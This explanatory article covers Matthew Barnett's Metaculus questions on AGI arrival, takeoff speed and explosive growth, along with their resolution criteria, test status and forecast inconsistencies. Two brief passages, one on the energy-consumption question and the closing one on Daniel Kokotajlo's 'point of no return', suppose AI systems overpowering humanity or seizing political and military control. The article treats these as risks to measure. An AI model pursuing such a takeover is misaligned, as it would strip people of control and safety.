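# Matthew Barnett's Metaculus questions on AGI timelines, takeoff and growth

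## The questions, their authors and how to read a Metaculus forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. People have argued for years about when it will arrive, how long it will then take to reach AI far beyond human ability (the "takeoff"), and whether the world economy will then grow faster than it ever has. They can't settle these arguments while the terms are vague. Between 2020 and 2022, the forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote a group of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that replace the vague terms with outcomes people can check, such as whether a single AI system passes a fixed list of tests or whether world output grows by 30% in one year. Forecasters call this operationalization. The resulting forecasts are cited well beyond the site, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists a question on AGI's arrival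 among the site's most cited.

Barnett has been a data scientist at Metaculus and a staff researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading. Fortune reported that Barnett left Epoch AI for the start-up Mechanize, and a March 2026 company profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle lists Barnett as a co-founder. Mechanize builds practice environments in which AI models attempt work tasks and are graded.

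### How a question opens and gets an answer

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, where thousands of people estimate the probability of future events and earn scores for accuracy. It resembles a prediction market, but forecasters enter probabilities directly instead of trading, and the site combines them.

Any registered user can propose a question. Volunteer moderators then accept it, reject it or send it back with comments, typically within a week or two according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. They also edit questions with "a free hand", according to the site's FAQ, so the person named on a question submitted it but may not have written all of it. Once forecasting begins, only administrators can change the text. They try not to change the terms, because people have already made forecasts based on them.

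A question has an open date, a close date after which nobody can update a forecast, and a resolution date, which is often a guess at when the answer will be known. Only administrators can resolve a question, and they do so once events have met its conditions or ruled them out. Barnett's question on 30% growth opened in January 2020, closes in April 2061 and is due to resolve in January 2100, so few of its forecasters can expect to see their final scores.

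The written conditions are called the resolution criteria, and a question is of little use without them. If someone posted only "When will AGI arrive?", one forecaster might have in mind a chatbot that passes for human and another a machine that can do any job. They would give different dates because they were predicting different events, and combining the dates would not produce a forecast of either event. They would also disagree later about whether AGI had arrived.

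Metaculus recommends that question writers use a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock and imagine whether a genuine clairvoyant could say for certain that the event happened. In its guidelines, Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example that does poorly on this test, because it's unclear how anyone would tell one kind of AI goal from another. It suggests writing several narrower questions on the same theme instead, which is more or less what Barnett did with AGI and takeoff.

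Technical terms don't always make a question clear enough to resolve. Metaculus administrators could not settle a question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", because researchers define ignition differently depending on the fusion method and on which energy inputs and outputs they count. In such cases, administrators declare a question "ambiguous" if the facts are too unclear, or "annulled" (an option since April 2023) if the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions were flawed. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

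A Metaculus question resolves by its criteria alone. The background text gives context and the title is a label, though Metaculus's approval checklist for moderators warns against titles that overstate or understate the criteria. Such a match is hard to achieve for AGI. The title of Barnett's best-known question, here called the general AI question, refers to "the first general AI system". Its criteria, as copied in February 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, define this as "a single unified software system" that passes a list of tests, so forecasters who follow the rules are predicting when a system will meet that definition.

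### Reading a date forecast

On a date question, each forecaster assigns probabilities to possible dates, and Metaculus combines these forecasts into one "community prediction". In late October 2026, the site displayed the community prediction for the general AI question as 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 – October 2036), with about 1,900 forecasters. The first date is the median, so the community thought a qualifying system was equally likely to appear before or after it. The dates in brackets are the quartiles, which means the community gave a 25% chance of a date before 26 March 2028, a 25% chance of one after October 2036, and a 50% chance of one in between.

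The forecast also gives a 25% chance that no system will have passed the tests by October 2036, so "Metaculus says AGI in 2030" is a poor summary. The range is lopsided, with its early end about two years and seven months before the median and its late end almost six years after. This is normal for forecasts of when something will first happen, because it can't happen before the forecast is made but could be delayed by decades.

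The day of the month in a forecast doesn't mean anything either. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* stood at 15 April 2030 in one reading from after 10 November 2026 and at 29 April in another. Both dates are more than six months earlier than the October figure.

The method of merging explains some of this jumpiness. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers them from the oldest (1) to the newest (N), and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. Newer forecasts count for far more. By the site's own rule of thumb, about √N people have to update in order to move the result substantially, which for 1,900 forecasters means 44. If all 1,900 forecasts still stood, the newest sixty or so would carry half the total weight. The headcount on the page is a bad guide to how many people are actually steering the date. (Bots don't count by default,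 and the site hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest.)

The weak AI question, an earlier and easier relative of the general AI question, had a forecast of 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 – 1 November 2029) on the same October page. The early end of that range had already passed. Taken literally, the community saw a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had appeared before 23 September, although nobody had resolved the question. This isn't necessarily a mistake. A date question resolves to the day on which events met the criteria, even if administrators decide the matter much later, so some forecasters may believe it has already happened. Others have probably just not updated their forecasts. Metaculus automatically withdraws idle forecasts, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime, but the weak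 AI question runs from 2020 to 2200, so that takes 18 years.

### Conditions and waiting times

A plain question is about whether or when something will happen, while a conditional question counts only if something else happens first. Barnett's conditional question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* concerns the probability that world output grows by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI is developed. The Metaculus forecast later stood at 58%, from 174 forecasters.

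The 58% is the chance of explosive growth if human-level AI arrives, so the chance of both happening must be lower. Someone who accepts the 58% and gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving should put the chance of both at 0.8 × 0.58, or about 46%. Metaculus annuls a conditional question when its condition fails, so if human-level AI never arrives, the forecasts will go untested.

The site also offers a formal version, the conditional pair, which joins two existing yes-or-no questions. Forecasters give the probability that the second question resolves yes if the first resolves yes, and again if the first resolves no. In the FAQ's example, they estimate the chance of rain tomorrow if it rains today and if it doesn't. If it does rain today, administrators annul the forecast for no rain today. Readers can compare the two probabilities to see how much the condition matters. They can't do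 this with the 58% alone, because it doesn't show what the same people would expect of the economy without human-level AI.

In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Barnett asked how long it would take to get from a weak AGI to the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions rather than acting in the world. The combined forecast of 233 people on Metaculus had a median of 19.1 months, with the middle half of the probability between 5 and 98 months and 14.6% beyond 360 months, where the question's scale ends. Because of that long tail, the mean wait is far longer than the median.

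Adding a median wait to a median date doesn't generally give the median date of the later event. The October 2026 median for the weak AI question was 3 September 2027. On the same page, a similar waiting-time question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), had a median of 28.1 months. Adding the two puts the arrival of superintelligence in January 2030. But when both distributions have long right-hand tails, the median of the total usually falls later than the sum of the medians. The two figures also came from different crowds, about 1,800 people for the date and 357 for the wait. In addition, the length of the wait depends on what counts as "weak AGI", which is disputed. Largely for this reason, the moderators' checklist discourages questions that depend on other Metaculus questions, on the grounds that the link "hides important complexity".

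### Who wrote which question

Metaculus credits the weak AI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), to "Anthony", probably the site's co-founder Anthony Aguirre, though the page shows no surname. People often mistakenly credit it to Barnett. The mix-up is understandable because he wrote the stricter general AI question, which opened seven months later under the same title without the word "weakly".

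Metaculus names Barnett as the author of six questions relevant here. Three are the general AI question, the 30% growth question and the question about the wait for an oracle. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) is about a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine could pass for human in conversation. The other two are *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020) and *What will be the real world GDP*, which is about the size of the world economy in the year AGI is deployed.

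Two more questions are attributed to Barnett only by secondhand sources. Forum comments and the prediction market site Manifold credit Barnett with Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), in which the judges try hard to identify the machine. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's estimates, credits Barnett with Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%*. Both attributions may well be right. The energy question's number falls between those of questions that opened in April and July 2022, so it probably dates from about then.

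Barnett's authorship is unconfirmed for three growth questions: Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), and one on the first year in which world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), which comes up in the same debates, opened nearly two years before the earliest question that Metaculus lists under Barnett's name.

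| Number | Opened | What forecasters estimate | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 736 | 29 March 2018 | Whether world output doubles over a complete 4-year interval before it first doubles in 1 year | Unconfirmed |
| 3477 | 14 January 2020 | Whether world output grows by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI | Barnett |
| 3479 | 18 January 2020 | Date of the first "weakly general" AI system | Anthony |
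| – | 11 February 2020 | World economic growth in 2030 | Barnett |
| 3648 | 3 May 2020 | Whether an AI passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet before 2030 | Barnett |
| 4123 | 5 May 2020 | Months from a weak AGI to the first superintelligent oracle | Barnett |
| 5121 | August 2020 | Date of the first general AI system, under stricter tests than 3479 | Barnett |
| 7018 | 4 May 2021 | Years between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% above every earlier year | Unconfirmed |
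| 9062 | 30 December 2021 | Months from a weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI | casens |
| 10574 | 7 April 2022 | Whether world output doubles over 8 years before it doubles over 2 | Unconfirmed |
| 11108 | Probably mid-2022 | First year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of every earlier year | Barnett, according to a forum commenter |
| 11861 | 19 July 2022 | Date on which an AI first passes a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Barnett, according to forum comments and Manifold |
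| – | Unconfirmed | World output in the year of AGI's deployment | Barnett |
| – | Unconfirmed | First year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level | Unconfirmed |

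## Defining general AI by a list of tests

The weak AI question and the general AI question each list four tests, and the answer to each is the date on which a single software system can pass all four. For the general AI question, Barnett replaced every test in the weak AI question with a harder one. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives the weak AI question's wording as of March 2023. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of Barnett's question on the prediction market site, gives an older version of the general AI question in full.

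| Ability | Weak AI question | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Consistently pass a Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd-type puzzles | 90% average on the Hendrycks question set (MMLU) |
| Problem-solving | 75th percentile on a full SAT math section, working from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level APPS coding problems, counting only the first answer |
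| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

The criteria don't explain these swaps, but the problems that most of them fix are fairly easy to see. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest, held for the last time in 2019. Its silver medal was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation, and nobody ever won it. Anyone applying the weak AI question today has to guess what would have won that medal. Barnett's version specifies a two-hour test in several media, with judges instructed to ask hard questions that favor the humans.

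To solve a Winograd puzzle, a system must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a person knows at once that "it" means the trophy. That is one narrow skill, whereas MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. APPS replaces school math with programming problems that a computer can mark, and a program has to pass every check to count. The "first answer" rule stops a system from generating a hundred programs and submitting the best one. The last test, the model car, takes place in the physical world instead of on a screen.

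Barnett's question also changes the human standard for its tests, from "easily completable by a typical college-educated human" in the weak AI question to "completable by at least some humans". Even that may overstate what one person can do. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates expert performance at just under 90%, but the estimate combines specialists' scores in different subjects, and probably no single person could reach that score.

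Forecasters expected AI to take longer to pass the stricter list of tests. According to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*, the community prediction in June 2022 was October 2028 for the weak AI question and April 2038 for the general AI question, a gap of nine and a half years. By October 2026, the gap had shrunk to about three years.

### One system, and three ways to resolve

Without further conditions, a developer could build a separate specialized system for each test and call the collection general. Both questions rule this out by requiring a "unified" system. In Barnett's version, the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an MMLU question, or to report its progress and identify objects while it builds the car. His version doesn't treat this as an extra test of introspection.

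The clause affects how people count the tests passed. In February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the weak AI question's four tests as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd puzzles to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. Those are three different models, so his count doesn't show that any one system had passed all three tests. This is probably a technicality, since newer models can generally do what older ones could. It is harder to say whether an AI agent would satisfy the clause if its language model wrote a separate program to play Montezuma's Revenge, ran it, and then described what happened. The clause dates from 2020, before such agents were common, and reasonable people could read it either way.

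The general AI question can resolve by any of three routes, whichever comes first:

- someone directly demonstrates a system that meets all four criteria;
- the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them;
- a committee of three, made up of Barnett and two AI experts whom Barnett picks "in good faith", decides by majority vote.

Two votes are enough for a decision, so Barnett would need to persuade only one of the two members Barnett chooses. The weak AI question has a similar committee, but it rules only when people dispute whether a system qualifies. Barnett's committee can rule without a dispute or even a demonstration. This helps if a system could obviously pass and nobody has run the tests, but it also means that the opinions of three people could settle a forecast made by 1,900 people.

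When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His statement doesn't resolve anything on Metaculus, though a statement from OpenAI that Astra could pass the two-hour test and assemble the Ferrari might.

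### How the criteria changed

The general AI question opened in August 2020, but at least three of its four current tests can't be original. MMLU came out in September 2020 and APPS in 2021, and the car criterion specifies a "circa-2021" model. Transpolitica copied the present four tests in June 2022, so the rewriting finished between 2021 and then. No dated copy of the earlier text seems to be in circulation, so it's hard to know what the first forecasters thought they were predicting.

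Metaculus has since loosened both lists. The June 2022 version of the general AI question required at least 75% on every MMLU task as well as the 90% average, but Metaculus later removed the 75% floor. Whether or not this was the reason, a 2024 audit of MMLU supports the change. It found errors in 57% of the virology questions checked, so even a perfect virologist might have scored below 75%.

The weak AI question originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in a system's training data. Our World in Data's copy still has that limit, but later copies don't. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text and rarely publish a full inventory, so outsiders had no practical way to check whether a system met the limit.

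The weak AI question's label changed too. In an early version, the four tests defined "an artificial general intelligence", but by March 2023 the same sentence defined only an "AI system". Forum users quoted the early version's criteria while Barnett was collecting feedback on a new question, apparently the stricter one.

What do edits like these do to a forecast? If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which AI first passes each test, and T is the date on which one system can pass them all, then

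T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

The slowest test sets the earliest possible date, so removing a requirement can make T earlier or leave it unchanged, but can't make it later. If everyone expects the robot test to be passed last, dropping the minimum MMLU score should barely change the forecast. Replacing one test with another can move the forecast by years in either direction.

The graph on the question page joins forecasts made under the old and new text into one line, so a sudden drop could mean that AI had improved or that the tests had got easier. People who forecast before an edit and never updated also stay in the average for a while, though their forecasts were based on the old text. For the general AI question, comparisons that start before June 2022 are suspect.

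### Which tests has AI passed?

The SAT is the easy test on the list. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the math section in OpenAI's 2023 tests, well above the 75th percentile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September 2026 the model was scoring 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, so a school math test would reveal little about what it can do.

The Winograd test is also met in substance, although GPT-3 is an odd model to credit. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just short of 90% on the original puzzles and at most 78% on Winogrande, the larger set that the question names as an example. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande. Models have improved a great deal since then, and developers have mostly stopped reporting the score.

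The main disagreement is over the Loebner-type Turing test. Mollick's claim for GPT-4.5 presumably rests on a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego. Judges there held five-minute text chats with a person and a model side by side, and they took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of rounds when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. Metaculus administrators noted that judges in past Loebner contests had asked Winograd questions, and they read the criterion as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The San Diego experiment doesn't meet that standard, because the chats were short and the judges were students and online volunteers rather than people who knew how to catch a chatbot.

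The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it's the only adversarial one. A judge can keep looking for new weaknesses as models improve, while a benchmark stays the same.

Others think Montezuma's Revenge is the only criterion left to meet. In the game, the player climbs around a pyramid full of traps and scores points so rarely that a program learning by trial and error gets almost no feedback. The hobbyist write-up *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* calls the weak AI question "resolved in spirit" and says this criterion is keeping it open. In its video game tests, Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, struggled with spatial relationships.

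Specialized programs can explore the whole first level, but too slowly. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. In *TopoExplore* (2026), a new exploration method reached all 24 rooms in 60% of runs, and the established method Go-Explore did so in 62%. The successful runs took a median of 43 million and 42 million frames respectively, or nearly 200 hours. These programs also can't talk about what they're doing, so they would fail the unified-system clause even if they met the time limit.

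General models have had the opposite problem. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on seven difficult Atari games without training it on them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model correctly worked out that it should get the key but consistently failed to make the moves needed to reach it.

GPT-4o is an old model now, and this result shouldn't count for much in late 2026. OpenAI reports a 99.9% score for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model kept compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans as it played. Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June 2026. Neither case demands the split-second jumps of Montezuma's Revenge. Still, the criterion allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, so a tester could presumably pause the game while the model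 thinks. It's quite possible that a current model could do it and nobody has published the run. (If someone does, expect an argument about whether a model that has read online walkthroughs "learned" the game from the screen.)

The MMLU requirement in the general AI question has been met, with OpenAI's o1 averaging about 92% in 2024. The APPS requirement is harder to judge, because developers moved on to newer coding benchmarks long before anyone had a reason to announce a 90% score on it. The best current models should find its interview-level puzzles easy, unless faulty checks in the dataset lower their scores, but someone would have to run the test and publish the result.

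The other two tests are the main obstacles. No developer appears to have shown a general system building the Ferrari or a comparable kit, and it is doubtful that one could. Nobody appears to have staged the two-hour conversation test with images and audio, so nobody knows how far systems are from passing it.

### Could the tests give the wrong answer?

A system might pass all four tests on Barnett's list and still not be general. Three of them are short questions, short programs and a two-hour chat. Only the model kit takes sustained work, and it comes with instructions. None requires a system to run a project for a month, notice halfway through that the plan is wrong, and fix it. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a related worry, that a "rigid model" unable to develop new capabilities for itself could qualify. Traders there put the chance of a yes at 76%, but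 only about seven took part.

Defenders reply that people who raise this objection forget the unified-system clause. They argue that one system that can chat, build, code and answer exam questions could surely do plenty of other things. This is a reasonable point, especially about the robot. But the clause only requires the system to be integrated and able to explain itself, so a developer could still train it heavily on all four tests. Results on the easier tests also give reason for doubt. Language models had excellent exam scores years before they could be trusted with a day's work, even though those abilities tend to go together in people.

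The tests could also miss a system that is far more capable than they require. Developers usually train their models not to claim to be human, so an honest model might fail a Turing test by refusing to pose as one. A model that could do all the world's office work would transform the economy even without a robot body, but the question wouldn't resolve until somebody connected the model to a robot. A company with such a model may also have little reason to organize a two-hour Turing test. In a Manifold discussion about how to define AGI for a prediction market, one participant saw "no way such a test will actually be performed" and wanted to drop the Turing test.

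Part of this can be fixed within the rules. A developer can instruct a model to play a human for a test, and the committee can act if nobody stages one. The criteria also accept a "sufficiently similar" demonstration of the robot's ability. But a system with no robotic ability would still fail. Some people think it should, because humans can use their hands and a machine that can't is missing something. For those who care mainly about economic effects, this is a reason to look at several questions instead of waiting for this one. If AI passes the conversation and coding tests years before the robotics test, separate forecasts will show the gap that a single date for the whole list would hide.

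### Barnett's replacement

A 2022 forum post collected testable definitions of AGI. It included the four tests from Barnett's general AI question, with the 75% floor, under the name "Barnettian AGI". Barnett replied that "this operationalization is out of date" and pointed to a new question as more thorough and clearer. This reply was about the general AI question, not the weak AI question, which the post listed separately.

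The replacement, which opened on 19 July 2022, has no robot, exam or coding test. It asks when an AI will first pass a Turing test that is long, informed and adversarial:

- "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- "Informed" means that all the judges and all the human participants have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails.
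- "Adversarial" means that the judges honestly try to unmask the AI and the human participants honestly try to show that they are human.

The test can use any media but must include natural language. The question resolves on the date of the first credible document reporting a pass, if Metaculus administrators judge the test well designed. They will try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules.

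Judges can ask about anything, including math, code or how to plan a month's work, so a developer can't prepare only for four known tests, as they could with a list. However, this approach doesn't test physical skill at all.

The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. Suppose ten judges each rank the AI and five human participants from most to least human. Twenty percent of five is one, so the AI passes if at least five judges rank it above at least one person, even if the other judges all correctly rank it last.

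This is a lower bar than being indistinguishable from a human. If the judges were guessing, each would put the AI last one time in six, and the AI would pass more than 99% of the time. The bar also depends on the size of the group. With six human participants, 20% is 1.2 people, so the AI has to outrank two of them.

The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor uses a similar test with a tougher ranking rule, but it doesn't require every participant to be an expert in AI's weaknesses. Three judges interview the computer and three humans by text, and each judge spends two hours with each of them. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it's human, and its median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans. Manifold's *AGI When?* cites both tests as models for a strict Turing test.

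In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030. The median date for Barnett's test was 10 May 2029, which implies a somewhat better than even chance by the same deadline. The expert participants may explain part of the difference, and the two forecasts come from different groups of people. Kurzweil and Kapor have also bet money on their test and argued publicly about it, so someone will probably hold it, while nobody is committed to holding Barnett's.

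## Defining takeoff and explosive growth by measurable thresholds

Even if we knew when the first general AI would arrive, we wouldn't know how quickly the world would change afterwards. Barnett and others have proposed three ways to measure this: the time between two AI milestones, the order in which the world economy reaches certain growth rates, and whether there is a single year of extraordinary growth.

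### Months between milestones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days, according to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Barnett's question about the wait for a superintelligent oracle had a median of 19.1 months in early 2025, which would be a moderate takeoff on that scale. Forecasters gave a 3.1% chance that the wait would be less than a day.

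The forecast depends a good deal on the endpoint. In November 2024, the median was 19.7 months for Barnett's oracle question and 42.2 months for a similar question by casens about the first "superintelligent AI" of any kind. An AI that could outthink everyone could presumably also answer questions, so it makes sense for the oracle to come first, but a gap of almost two years is hard to believe. The two groups of forecasters probably just disagreed. By October 2025 the medians were closer, at 22.4 months for Barnett's question and 32.6 for the other.

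The starting point is also a problem. If takeoff is measured from the public demonstration of a weak AGI, and nobody runs the tests until years after a system could have passed them, the measured takeoff will look short even if the real one was slow.

### The order of economic doublings

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested measuring takeoff by economic output instead. His definition calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses the same wording. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling, and a later Metaculus question covers that version.

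If output grows at a steady annual rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3%, roughly the recent world rate | 23 years |
| 9.1% | 8 years |
| 18.9% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 41.4% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

Even a "slow" takeoff would have the world economy growing about six times as fast as it does now for four years. "Slow" refers to how much warning people would get before the most extreme growth.

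AI could also improve gradually and still fail this test. The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that the AI-driven part of the economy starts tiny, so it could grow steadily for years before it visibly changes the total.

A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* works through the arithmetic for an economy in which AI can fully substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 1 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output also reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

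If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is half of human output. By then, total output has grown by about 50% over the previous four years, or somewhat more if human output grew at an ordinary rate, so the takeoff counts as fast. In this simple model, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is close to AI output tripling each year.

In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling would come before the one-year doubling (222 forecasters) and a 61% chance that the eight-year doubling would come before the two-year doubling (45 forecasters). These forecasts are roughly consistent. But Kiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked more simply whether any four-year doubling would happen before 2050, and 92 forecasters gave it 43%. A slow takeoff before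 2050 would include such a doubling, so at most 43 of the 57 percentage points can come from before 2050. Either forecasters place much of the probability of a slow takeoff after 2050, or the two groups disagree. The first explanation sits awkwardly with Metaculus having scheduled Christiano's question to resolve in 2050.

### One extreme year

A single year of 30% growth, as in Barnett's conditional question, wouldn't double the economy, but growth hasn't come close to that rate in modern times.

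The usual argument for expecting explosive growth is a feedback loop. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded research on the question, reports that many models of economic growth become explosive once machines can readily replace workers. More output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas, which raise output again. The loop is weaker in today's economy because people can't turn extra output into extra workers nearly as quickly.

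In October 2024, the median forecast on Barnett's conditional question was 57% but the mean was 51.7%, so some of its 165 forecasters must have given very low probabilities. The median was almost the same a year later.

A rebound from a disaster can meet a threshold of 30% annual growth. Suppose a war or pandemic cuts world output from 100 to 70, and output recovers to 95 the following year. Output has grown 36% in a year, but the world is still poorer than before the disaster. The 130% threshold avoids this problem by comparing each year's output with the highest of any earlier year, so output in this example would have to exceed 130 to count. The title of Barnett's conditional question mentions only growth, so a rebound might count there unless the detailed criteria exclude it.

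Barnett spelled out the threshold in *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, on the prediction market site Manifold. If the highest output through 2025 is $100 trillion, output in 2026 has to exceed $130 trillion. Inflation-adjusted figures from any one highly credible institution, such as the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund or the United Nations, are enough, though Barnett can exclude a source as unreliable.

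The energy question applies the same 130% threshold to world energy consumption, which covers a scenario that GDP might miss. If AI systems overpowered humanity and took the world's resources, human trade would collapse, and measured GDP with it. But the AI systems would still need power for their computers and factories, so energy use could rise sharply.

In practice, the difference between the economic and energy forecasts can't show how likely people think an AI takeover is, though in principle it could. In December 2024, the energy question on Metaculus had a median of August 2082 (December 2040 – March 2196), about three decades later than the medians for the economic version in 2025. Forecasters apparently think the economy could grow by 30% in a year without energy use keeping up, which is plausible if much of the new output is software. The energy question also had only 39 forecasters,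 too few to conclude much from the difference.

### Do the forecasts agree?

These questions overlap enough for readers to check them against one another, and some of them clash badly.

| What forecasters estimate | Date of forecast | Median (middle 50%) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year in which output exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | October 2025 | January 2055 (December 2035 – 2123) | 114 |
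| The same | February 2026 | October 2059 (August 2038 – 2134) | 114 |
| Chance of the same by January 2043 | December 2024 | 16% | 37 |
| Years from AGI until output is 25% above every earlier year | October 2025 | 3.36 (−1.59 to 13.7) | 65 |
| Highest growth in any year this century | August 2026 | 11.3% (7.21–28.9%) | 52 |
| Average annual growth five years after AGI | October 2026 | 7.41% (3.38–11.6%) | 35 |

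The forecast for the 130% threshold conflicts most with the one for Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*. In February 2026, forecasters gave output a 50% chance of passing the threshold by October 2059. In August 2026, forecasters on the other question gave less than a 25% chance that growth would reach even 29% in any year of the century. Definitions can't explain this, because output that is 30% above its previous peak must also be at least 30% above the previous year's. The second probability should therefore be the higher one.

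Different groups of forecasters can disagree about nearly the same event. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave an 84.4% chance that output wouldn't pass the threshold by January 2043, or about a 16% chance that it would. Forecasts on the question about the threshold's date implied more than a 25% chance by January 2043, in both October 2025 and February 2026. Barnett's Manifold market on the threshold has stood at 45%.

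Some of this is due to the small number of forecasters. Metaculus's *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) lists the 130% threshold as a similar question and showed its median as October 2050 in July 2025. By February 2026, the median had moved nine years later. By Metaculus's rule of thumb, about 11 of 114 forecasters have to update to move a forecast substantially.

Adding medians produces another apparent contradiction. In October 2025, the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) listed a median of June 2033 for the general AI question. The page for Barnett's conditional question listed a median of 3.36 years from AGI to output 25% above that of every earlier year. Adding these gives late 2036, but the median for the 130% threshold was January 2055.

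Long tails explain some of this 18-year gap. If the two waits are independent, a rough calculation from their quartiles puts the combined median at around 2041 instead of 2036. The step from 25% to 30% growth probably adds little, because an economy accelerating through 25% should reach 30% soon afterwards, if it gets there at all. Part of the remaining gap, which is well over a decade, may come from the meaning of "AGI", since someone answering the 25% question might have in mind a much more capable system than one that passes the four tests. The rest is probably disagreement between the 65 people who forecast the wait and the 114 who forecast the date.

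The forecast of 7.41% growth five years after AGI is also hard to reconcile with a median wait of three or four years for a year of 25% growth. At 7.41% a year, output takes almost ten years to double. Growth could spike and then fall back, or the spike could come more than five years after AGI, but it seems more likely that these 35 people expected slower growth.

A rough calculation puts the combined median for superintelligence at about the end of 2031, a year after the Metaculus median for general AI, so the forecasts are mostly consistent. Adding the October 2026 medians for weak AI and for the wait from weak AI to superintelligence instead gives January 2030, ten months before general AI. Even that order wouldn't be absurd, because the general AI question requires a system that can assemble a model car, and a superintelligent AI might not have a robot body.

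### Is GDP the right thing to measure?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people rely too much on GDP when they discuss takeoff. Kokotajlo cares most about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI, and argues that it could easily come before growth picks up. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. A political or military takeover might be quicker, and might need only one brilliant system that costs a million dollars a day to run, which is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Rival powers might also hoard their best AI, so that it never reaches the market.

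Kokotajlo offers colonial history as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population, for example, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than the world total, but still thought the point of no return could come first.

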